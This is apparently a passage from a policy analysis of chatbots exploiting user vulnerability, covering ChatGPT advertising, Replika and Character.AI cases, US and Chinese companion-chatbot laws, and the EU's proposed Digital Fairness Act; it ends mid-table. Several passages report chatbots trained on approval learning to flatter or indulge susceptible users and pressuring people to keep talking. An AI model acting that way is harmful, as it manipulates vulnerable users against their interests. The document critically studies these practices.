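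Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. A model with a profile of the person may easily beat a human debater yet be hardly more persuasive than the same model using a good general argument. As with the shopping app's three techniques, matching the approach to the person helps only if different people respond best to different approaches. In a political discussion, a clear argument with plenty of facts may work best for nearly everyone, in which case information about age or party membership adds little.

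People's feelings about a chatbot also predict their behavior poorly. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

These results offer only limited reassurance about exploitation. Most of the profiles contained demographic facts and opinions, and the goal was usually to change a view. The large persuasion studies did not test whether a chatbot could get someone to act once by choosing a moment of weakness, as a seller does by waiting until a customer is tired or desperate.

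### Advertising and memory in deployed chatbots

By August 2026, OpenAI was showing advertisements to users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. It chose the ads by the topic of the current conversation and did not use past chats or stored memories, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. The current conversation alone can reveal a money problem, for example when a user asks how to postpone a loan payment.

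In October, the news site 404 Media bought ads to see how the system worked. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that advertisers can also upload lists of people they want to reach. OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matching users, usually deletes the files within 24 hours, and does not let advertisers see who matched.

This option lets advertisers use an inference made elsewhere to target ads in the chatbot. The shopping app's owner could upload the e-mail addresses of its 50,000 customers with impulsivity scores above 70. If half of them used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's terms allowed such a list, the owner could advertise to those 25,000 people there, although OpenAI had never assessed anyone's impulsivity.

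The companies' limits on sensitive topics have changed quickly. When OpenAI announced its advertising tests in January 2026, it said that ads would not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. The two positions may be compatible, because a company can allow ads for health products without showing them beside conversations about illness. But a company can easily remove limits it set for itself.

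Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements, initially outside the EU and Britain. It excluded topics such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. These exclusions, like the GDPR's special categories, do not cover debt, loneliness or poor self-control.

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on its memory of a user's past conversations when it answers, unless the user turns this off. This saves people from repeating themselves, but it also lets something they confessed months earlier influence a reply. Williams and colleagues warn that when a chatbot has memory, a user's feedback could unintentionally lead it to behave harmfully with that user alone.

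### What has been shown, and where

| Finding | In experiments | In deployed products |
|---|---|---|
| Models can infer traits from chats | Yes, including from real ChatGPT histories, but weakly for personality | Not shown as a company's practice |
| Training on approval singles out susceptible users | Yes, with simulated users | Not shown |
| Chatbots pressure people to stay | Yes, and people stay longer | Yes, in five of six companion apps, but without data on their real users |
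| A personal profile adds persuasive force | Sometimes, but little in the largest studies | Not shown |
| Conversation topics determine advertisements | Not needed | Yes, in ChatGPT |

No study has yet shown the whole sequence of a chatbot inferring a real person's weakness, using it, and leading that person to act against their own interests. Outsiders would struggle to find such a case even if it were common. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements, but establishing why a system chose a particular message, and what would have happened without it, requires the company's own records.

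Suppose the shopping app adds a chat assistant and trains it on customers' ratings. If 2% of a million customers give higher ratings to flattery about purchases they cannot afford, the assistant might learn to encourage those 20,000 people while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its average rating would rise slightly, and the company's engineers would have no obvious reason to look further. The company could check by comparing what the assistant tells customers who return most of their orders with what it tells the rest.

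## Companion chatbots in the courts and legislatures, 2023 to 2026

A companion chatbot is a conversational system that people use, or a company offers, as a friend, partner or confidant. Regulators and bereaved families began to act against these products before most of the research on them was published, and legislators followed. Most of the resulting rules protect children.

### Replika and the Italian regulator

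Replika, made by the American company Luka, gives each user a "virtual friend" that can also act as a therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press tests in which the app gave children wholly unsuitable replies. Replika asked new users only for a name, an e-mail address and a gender, and it did not block users who said they were underage. Luka advertised the app as a way to improve users' mood and calm their anxiety, which the Garante thought increased the risk to emotionally vulnerable adults. Because Replika had no way of telling children from adults, the order covered everyone in Italy.

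In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met certain conditions. Luka added an age check at registration, a 24-hour wait before a rejected user could enter another date of birth, and a way to report inappropriate replies. It also promised to end sexual conversations in Italy and to offer a free version and a paid "romantic" one, with the payment card as a further age check.

The Garante nevertheless fined Luka 5 million euros for its conduct before the order, as Garante privacy's *AI* (2025) announced. The decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of data, had given users inadequate information, and had not checked users' ages. Some faults remained in 2025. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app, and users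 could get around the 24-hour wait by opening a private browser window.

These grounds are narrower than the first order's concern about fragile adults. That order had also cited Article 9 of the GDPR, on special-category data. Luka replied that users give explicit consent by spontaneously sharing sensitive details. This is a weak argument, since users who tell a chatbot about their depression have not thereby agreed to what the company does with the information. But the Garante did not include Article 9 among the infringements it listed in 2025, so it left the point undecided.

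Luka also explained that it trained its model on reactions such as "love" and "meaningless", ratings of "happy", "neutral" or "sad", and snippets of the related conversations, after removing names and other identifiers. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, training on this kind of approval signal led a simulated therapist to indulge dependent users, an effect that removing names does not prevent. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka develops the model.

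Luka has appealed, and its chances may be better than they looked in 2025, because a Rome court annulled the Garante's 15-million-euro fine against OpenAI in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), that ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, so it does little to settle whether either company treated its users lawfully.

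### The families' lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. She argued that the app was a defective product, designed to make children dependent on it. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Google responded that it had not built or managed the app.

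Character Technologies argued mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. The settlement leaves the speech question open for higher courts. Character.AI had by then stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

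The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that he had broken the terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

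These accounts come from the two sides, not from a court, but both describe a system that repeatedly recognised a boy's distress. If they are right, the dispute is about whether OpenAI did enough in response, and a ban on inferring users' distress would not have helped him.

The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 (Associated Press, *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, carried in The Answer Detroit). It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies normally end in a staff report instead of a penalty, and they can be slow. The agency began a study of social media companies'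 data practices in 2020 and took almost four years to finish it.

### What the American statutes require

New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Oregon and Washington passed theirs in March 2026, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) also lists Idaho and Nebraska among the states that passed laws that year. In September 2026 California went much further with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

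| Law | Persons protected | Main requirements | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | All users | Crisis referrals; notice that the companion is not human, repeated every three hours | Attorney general |
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Crisis referrals; break reminders for minors every three hours | Anyone a violation has injured |
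| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Crisis referrals; hourly notices and a ban on manipulative techniques for minors | Anyone injured, and the attorney general |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Crisis referrals and further intervention; limits on emotional pressure on minors | Anyone injured |
| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Time limits, banned techniques, limits on data use, audits | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

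New York can collect penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Under California's SB 243, a claimant can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. Such fixed sums, known as statutory damages, matter because a family may find it very hard to put a dollar value on a child's emotional dependence. Sources disagree on whether Oregon provides them. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists statutory damages only for California and Washington, but *A View from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also lists them for Oregon.

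The laws also define a companion differently. As Gluck explains, California and Washington define it by what a system can do, so a general assistant that can sustain a human-like relationship may be covered even if its maker didn't intend it to be a companion. Oregon's narrower definition covers a system designed to simulate companionship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.

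SB 243's extra duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. Critics quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) objected that this makes it easy for companies to claim ignorance. Oregon's duties also apply when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and Washington's when a chatbot is directed to minors. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, with penalties of $25,000 per violation. Newsday reports that the technology industry had argued the bill would also take away useful tools such as AI tutors.

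Adam's Law replaces the test of a company's knowledge with a choice. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine users' ages, mainly through the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store will supply, or treat every user as a child for most purposes.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without giving a date, so the deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The new safeguards do not start until 1 July, so California children may go six months without the three-hour reminders or anything to replace them.

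### Rules against clinging

Washington's legislature said it was regulating companion chatbots because they can hold "prolonged, personalized, and emotionally adaptive" conversations (*Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026). The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from using manipulative techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists techniques including excessive praise, prompting the user to return for companionship, encouraging isolation from family and friends, and simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave.

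Oregon's equivalent is shorter. When a minor wants to end a conversation, the chatbot may not send a message that "simulates emotional distress" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Companies must also prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors.

Adam's Law has similar but more detailed rules. A chatbot may not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, claim a special understanding of the child, suggest that the child needs to return often, or flatter the child out of proportion to the context. It may not ask for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The law also restricts features beyond what the chatbot says. By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day and receives no push notifications, and the chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into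 later ones. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

Beyond these defaults, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent the listed behaviour, so a single reply of that kind would not necessarily break the law. But no one has to prove that the reply changed what the child did, whereas under the EU's AI Act an authority must show distorted behaviour and significant harm. A child or parent who sues under Adam's Law must still show actual harm, but a public prosecutor can enforce the rules without a harmed child coming forward.

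If a law lists prohibited techniques, a system trained to keep people talking can find one that isn't listed. For example, promising one more thing to say worked well in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, but it simulates no distress, so Oregon's rule on departures would probably not cover it. Washington and California also forbid discouraging minors from taking breaks. That might cover the technique, though a company could say that it had only offered another topic. The default time limits avoid this problem because they end a session after an hour, whatever the chatbot says. However, they would also cut off a child who was using the same chatbot to revise for an exam.

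Adults get much less protection than minors. New York's and Washington's laws give them regular reminders that they are talking to a machine, and every state in the table provides for crisis referrals. But the rules on emotional pressure cover only minors, so a lonely 70-year-old widower whose companion begs him to stay has no claim under them.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules apply more widely. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction simulating human personality, thinking and communication, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Risks including emotional dependence and psychological harm prompted the rules, according to Latham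 & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits (Macau Post Daily, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026).

China's draft measures of December 2025, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a marked expansion of the country's AI governance, were more explicit than any American statute about the duty to monitor users. They would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent users were on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would also have barred providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and from training models on users' conversations without separate consent unless another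 law allowed it. The final measures may word these duties differently.

A duty to measure dependence would give a regulator something to inspect, but it would also require every provider to keep an estimate of how attached each user is. A company would need that same information to decide whom to charge more. In China, the state could also demand these records for its own purposes. The Chinese draft required providers to protect privacy while making these assessments, but users would find it hard to check whether they did.

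### Recognising distress without exploiting it

The American statutes contain a milder form of the same problem. Washington requires "reasonable methods" for identifying expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders. Oregon requires evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal thoughts and intent, and further intervention if a user continues to express them. Some users say outright that they want to die, but others only hint, so a company that takes the duty seriously will build a classifier that estimates risk from indirect signs.

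Age checks raise the same issue. One of the Garante's objections to Replika in 2025 was that it asked users to confirm their age only when they said unambiguously that they were minors, and not when there were other clear indications. A data protection authority was therefore ordering a company to draw more inferences from intimate conversations. California avoids this by relying on an age bracket from the phone, but that makes the phone's operating system responsible for the age information.

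Such detection makes many mistakes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about seven false alarms for every true one. These false alarms hardly matter if the response is a helpline number, but they matter a good deal if it is a message to a parent, especially when the parent is the cause of the distress.

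Adam's Law deals with this by setting a higher threshold for the more intrusive step. When a company determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent (unless that would risk serious harm to the child), connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's text lets them choose the crisis line instead. A company that notifies a parent must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This creates a lasting record of a child in crisis, which may be valuable evidence for a family like Adam Raine's, but a leak would be serious.

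Laws require companies to infer that a user is in crisis much more often than they restrict what else companies may do with that inference. SB 243 and Oregon's law keep personal details out of the public reports on crisis referrals, but that restriction does not stop a company from using a crisis flag to choose the next advertisement it shows the user. New York's law is likewise about detection and disclosure.

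Adam's Law goes furthest among the American chatbot statutes. A company may not sell personal information that it gathers from a child through the chatbot, or use it to target advertising at the child. It may use the information only for permitted purposes, such as providing the service the child requested. The company may still base advertisements on an interest in goods that the child expressed during the session, but it may not use that information to build a profile. For example, it may show an advertisement for shoes to a boy who asks about running shoes, but it should not advertise diet pills to a boy who says he hates his body.

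The law uses the California general privacy act's definition of personal information, which includes inferences that a company draws to profile someone's psychological trends. A flag that marks a user as despairing should therefore count as personal information. A company might argue that it generated the flag itself and did not "gather" it through the chatbot, but that reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

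Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 can also protect adults. It covers health information that a company infers from other data. Companies need consent to collect more of it than a requested service requires, and signed authorisation to sell it. An inferred risk of suicide fits the Act's definition of health data well, but ordinary loneliness probably does not unless the company treats it as a sign of a mental health condition. In the EU, the GDPR requires companies to collect data for specified purposes, which would also restrict reuse, though nobody has yet fully tested this requirement against a companion chatbot.

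### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt them.

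An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one did not deter Oregon, Washington and California from passing chatbot laws in 2026. The Oregon and Washington laws are due to take effect in January 2027. The order said that the proposed federal law should not pre-empt state rules on child safety, which gives legislators a practical reason, besides the deaths that prompted these laws, to write them for minors. A state that wanted to protect lonely adults from chatbots that press them to keep talking could not count on the same exception.

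The First Amendment may prove a greater threat than pre-emption. A rule against excessive praise restricts what a chatbot may say, and Judge Conway's early ruling does not bind other courts. Time limits and restrictions on data use restrict speech less directly and may be easier to defend. Adam's Law has an influential supporter in OpenAI, which said the measure combines strong protections with continued access to useful tools.

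### The shopping app's assistant

A shopping app's chat assistant might remember its customers, ask how their divorce is going and tell them that they deserve something nice. The company would say that the assistant is a customer-service tool. California exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and Oregon has a similar exemption. Washington's exemption excludes bots that both sustain a relationship and produce replies likely to elicit emotional responses, so this assistant is very likely regulated there. IAPP warns that a brand using a chatbot to build loyalty may easily become subject to regulation. In California, the company would have to explain how asking about a divorce is only customer service.

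Even if the laws apply, they do little for the adult customer. She would receive a crisis referral if she spoke of suicide and, in Washington, reminders that the assistant is not human. The rules on praise and emotional dependence would not stop the assistant from flattering her into buying another jacket. A 15-year-old would be much better protected once Adam's Law is in force, since it covers both the flattery and the use of what she confides for advertising. In California, the adult would share that protection only if the company chose not to determine its users' ages. A company that makes its money from impulsive adults has a strong reason to establish that she is one.

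## The proposed Digital Fairness Act of November 2026

Most of the new chatbot rules on emotional pressure do not cover adults. The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect consumers of every age against every kind of trader, online or in a shop. It would repeal the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its substance into a regulation, which applies in all member states without national laws to implement it. It would also add a chapter of new rules on digital practices, several of which concern the use of people's weaknesses.

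### What the Fitness Check found

The proposal grew out of the Fitness Check, a review published in October 2024 in which the European Commission examined how three consumer directives had worked between 2017 and 2023. The Commission concluded that the directives were still necessary but left gaps and legal uncertainties, as it recalls in the opening memorandum of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing from before the proposal, also cites weak enforcement and traders' lack of incentive to do more than the minimum.

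The Commission considered some kinds of personalisation unfair. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act*, a law firm's summary, gives examples including prices that vary with a shopper's device or browsing history and advertisements that exploit emotional states or financial stress. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* distinguishes advertising that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, from advertising that uses other information about a person's vulnerability, such as emotional or financial distress. In 2026, the Commission wrote a specific ban for sensitive data but none for distress.

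The headline figures cover harmful digital practices in general. RPC's *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act* reports an estimate of at least 7.9 billion euros a year in financial harm, or about 18 euros for each person in the EU. The estimate covers dark patterns, influencer marketing and addictive features as well as personalised pricing. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement from the federation of European consumer organisations, cites a 2022 study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. The 97% figure does not show how many services tailor their pressure to each user, because some dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes, look the same to everyone.

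Before choosing among policy options for the proposal, the Commission compared them in an impact assessment. The assessment estimates that the new rules could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm a year, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). That total is not comparable with the estimate of 7.9 billion, because it includes the value of lost time. Neither figure isolates what businesses earn by identifying when a particular person is vulnerable.

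### Who would count as vulnerable

The 2005 directive has a special rule for groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new Article 5(3) lists disability, age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Commission took these words from Article 9(c) of the directive, where they describe one factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive.

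Moving the phrase also changes what a trader has to know. Under Article 9(c), the trader must be aware of the misfortune and use it to influence the customer, whereas under Article 5(3) it is enough that the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the vulnerability. A company with an implicit model would find it harder to deny foreseeability than awareness.

Commentators disagree about how generous Article 5(3) is. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from a category such as age or disability. They see this as codifying an interpretation that had emerged over the years. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), complains that "being vulnerable is no longer enough".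 She points out that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how someone responds to a seller, and that companies infer such states from behaviour. A court may not consider tiredness or loneliness grave enough to impair a person's judgement, even though it makes them easier to persuade.

Both views are defensible because they start from different baselines. The new list is longer than the 2005 list, so it may now cover a person in grief or serious debt. Someone with a short illness might lose a little protection, since an infirmity is not always a disability. But the bar still seems high to anyone who accepts the idea of digital vulnerability, because most of the states in which people give in to a seller are ordinary and pass within a day. A system that learns when each customer is likely to give in probably earns more from these brief states than from rare crises.

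CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, thinks the definition is too wide. It reads the definition as covering addictions and financial distress, according to *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026). The association calls the definition "vague, dynamic, and subjective" and fears that companies will have to monitor their users to foresee their troubles. This is a fair objection to an open-ended duty of foresight, but it does not help a company that already scores its customers.

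### A design ban for every trader

Article 10(1) prohibits online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which binds only platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 has neither limit, so it would apply to a shop that sells only its own stock. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of the new digital chapter is automatically unfair, so an authority that proves a breach does not also have to satisfy the general test of unfairness.

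An annex lists ten deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibited such designs, but says that regulators needed complex assessments to establish unfairness while the designs spread. The law firm blog Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* attributes some of the uncertainty to the 2005 directive, which does not define dark patterns. A list spares regulators most of the assessment, as the directive's existing list did for the Dutch authority in the case about *Fortnite*'s false deadlines.

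Lists of banned practices can also be too broad. CCIA Europe warns that the ban on repeated prompts might cover reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. Legislators could avoid this with an exception for security and privacy messages.

The Commission could add designs to the list by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted by the legislature. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the power's limits, because EU law reserves the essential elements of a rule for Parliament and the Council. In principle, the Commission could use the power to blacklist interfaces that time their offers by a customer's inferred susceptibility. A company would reply that such a large restriction on personalisation is for legislators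 to decide.

### The advertising ban that is missing

Article 12 prohibits advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses special-category data. This extends the Digital Services Act's advertising rules to traders that are not platforms. Article 13 prohibits personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

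According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which Article 12 does not contain. If "vulnerable" means the same in Article 13 as in Article 5(3), the two articles protect people as follows.

| Whom the trader singles out | Profiled advertising (Article 12) | Harmful personalised prices (Article 13) |
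|---|---|---|
| A child known to be under 18 | Ban applies | Ban applies |
| An adult with depression, identified from health data | Ban applies | Ban applies if the depression impairs her judgement or is a disability |
| An adult in serious debt | No ban | Ban applies if the debt is grave enough to impair her judgement |
| A lonely adult | No ban | Ban applies only in severe cases |
| A healthy adult who buys on impulse | No ban | Probably no ban |

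In the third row, the strangest case, a lender could not use its prediction that a woman is about to miss her rent to charge her a harmful personalised price, but Article 12 would let it use the same prediction to advertise an expensive loan to her. The AI Act might still forbid the advertisement, but only if an authority could prove that it distorted behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm.

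The omission is also odd because the Commission president's mission letter of September 2024 to the commissioner responsible for consumers asked for action on online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The Commission presents the proposal as a response to that mandate. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog gives no reason why the ban disappeared. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected another option, switching off addictive features by default, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Her account does not connect the two decisions, though the same worry could have applied to advertising.

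Articles 5(3) and 10 may already cover the worst advertisements, but an authority would have to show in each case that the advertisement was likely to manipulate or distort. A specific ban would have spared the authority some of that work. It would have needed its own definition of exploitation, since a debt charity also uses signs of financial distress to decide who sees its advertisements.

### Reasonable certainty and the duty to look

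Articles 12 and 13 do not oblige traders to process additional personal data to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Without this rule, a shop might have to investigate the age, finances and health of every visitor to its website. The proposal leaves age checks to the KIDS Act. But this rule and the requirement of reasonable certainty make both bans narrower than they first appear.

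A numerical example shows how much a certainty requirement can leave out. Suppose that a shop's software estimates each customer's probability of being in severe financial distress, and that a court treats 90% as reasonable certainty. The estimate is 95% for 1,000 customers and 30% for another 20,000. If the estimates are accurate, the smaller group contains 950 people in distress and the larger group contains 6,000. The share whom Article 13 protects is then

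950 / (950 + 6,000) ≈ 0.14.

The shop could charge harmful personalised prices to the other 20,000 customers while knowing that almost a third of them were in distress. An authority might argue that the shop was reasonably certain about the group, even if not about any one member. But the article refers to what the trader knows about the consumer, so that argument would require a broad reading of the text. A test of what the trader should have foreseen, like the one in Article 5(3), would fit such statistical knowledge better.

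The two articles give a company an advantage if it doesn't examine its data, as a lenient test for gambling operators would. A shop that combined its customers' late payments, overdrafts and returned orders to protect those in trouble would gain the knowledge that makes it liable. The word "additional" limits this advantage somewhat, because it suggests that a trader may not ignore a conclusion it has already drawn.

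### An off switch for compulsive use

Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the article mostly requires companies to let people turn such features off. The Commission goes further in its preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, calling on the companies to phase out infinite scroll or disable it by default.

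The people who most need an off switch may be the least likely to use it. Domínguez de Olazábal compares Article 17 with cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that public annoyance became an argument for weaker privacy law. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. Because this group chose to respond and already supported action, the figure does not measure what most consumers want, but it makes it harder for the Commission to claim that the people asking for regulation would be content with an off switch.

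Article 29 partly addresses the problem by forbidding any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter, so a company could not hide the off switch behind several menus. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants legislators to clarify whether a feature with an off switch could still be manipulative under Article 10. They should probably say that it could. Otherwise a company could point to the off switch to defend a design that exploits people's inability to stop.

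A definition in Article 3 may matter more for companion chatbots than the switch does. It clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a *transactional decision*, the kind of choice that EU consumer law protects from distortion. Under the proposal, an authority could therefore challenge a chatbot that delays a goodbye by promising to say one more thing, the tactic De Freitas and colleagues tested, even when the user is an adult and buys nothing. The authority would still have to prove the distortion, and an extra minute or so in one conversation would be weak evidence. Records of the same appeal night after night would be more persuasive.

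### Fines, reactions and timetable

The change from a directive to a regulation is partly meant to let the Commission investigate some cross-border infringements itself, since it can enforce only rules that apply directly. It could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases that national authorities handle, member states must allow maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with 10 billion euros of turnover worldwide and 500 million in those countries, the Commission's limit would be 600 million euros, while a national limit set at the minimum would be 20 million. The Commission's powers depend on a second proposal, which revises the rules on cooperation between consumer authorities.

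CCIA Europe objects that several authorities would supervise the same practices under different laws, and would prefer that the EU enforce its existing laws. The objection has some basis, since data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities may already share responsibility for a chatbot or a personalised advertisement. But this overlap does not mean that several laws cover every practice, and stricter enforcement of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act would not affect a shop outside its scope.

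BEUC supports the proposal and calls for "clear redlines" where websites exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. Its statement came the day before the Commission published the text, so it supports the aims, not the wording of Article 12. In *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) calls the proposal a missed opportunity that fixes a few problems but leaves consumers exposed to online tracking and the trade in their data. The proposal does concentrate on what traders do with profiles, and would leave much of the data collection behind them unchanged.

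Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. Parliament has passed resolutions asking for a law on targeted advertising and addictive design, so it may well try to restore the missing ban. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for redesigning so many interfaces. The Digital Services Act took about 22 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, legislators would adopt the Digital Fairness Act in September 2028, and it would apply from the autumn of 2029.

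### The shopping app under the proposal

Article 10 would apply to the shopping app even if it sold only its own jackets. The app's countdown is real, so it is not a fake notification. But if the app showed the offer again each time a customer dismissed it, it might break the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision. An authority would not have to prove how the offer affected the customer.

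Without such repetition, the authority would have to show that the timer is likely to manipulate. The A/B test and the score would again be its best evidence. The company would point out that Article 10(1) refers to interfaces that deceive, manipulate or "otherwise" distort behaviour. This suggests that manipulation is itself a form of material distortion, so the authority would still have to prove that the timer impaired her ability to decide. The argument about true deadlines and real discounts would therefore continue, but under a ban that explicitly mentions manipulation.

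Article 5(3) would help a customer whose run of purchases followed a death in the family, but probably not one who was just tired and impulsive at one in the morning. Article 12 would let the app send either customer a targeted advertisement when she was most vulnerable, if she was an adult and the score contained no special-category data. A general ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities could have prevented this, with the company's own score as the main evidence.

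Only high scorers see the discount, so it is a personalised price, but they pay less than everyone else. To apply Article 13, an authority would therefore have to find the harm in the purchases themselves, such as the 720 euros a year that the timers might cost a frequent customer. It would then have to show that the company was reasonably certain she was vulnerable, which a high impulsivity score is unlikely to prove. If the company deleted the score and kept an implicit model, it would be even harder to show that anyone was certain enough. Deleting the score would matter less under Articles 5(3) and 10, which depend on what the company should foresee and what its interface is likely to do.

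## Whether the inference itself should be restricted

None of the EU laws covered so far stops the shopping app from working out how impulsive its customers are, as long as the company has a lawful ground under the GDPR. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would not change that. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education shows that legislators can prohibit an inference outright, but that ban does not apply to shops. The main proposals differ in what a company could still compute and what it could do with the result.

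| Option | May the company infer impulsivity? | What may it do with the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the inference | No | Nothing |
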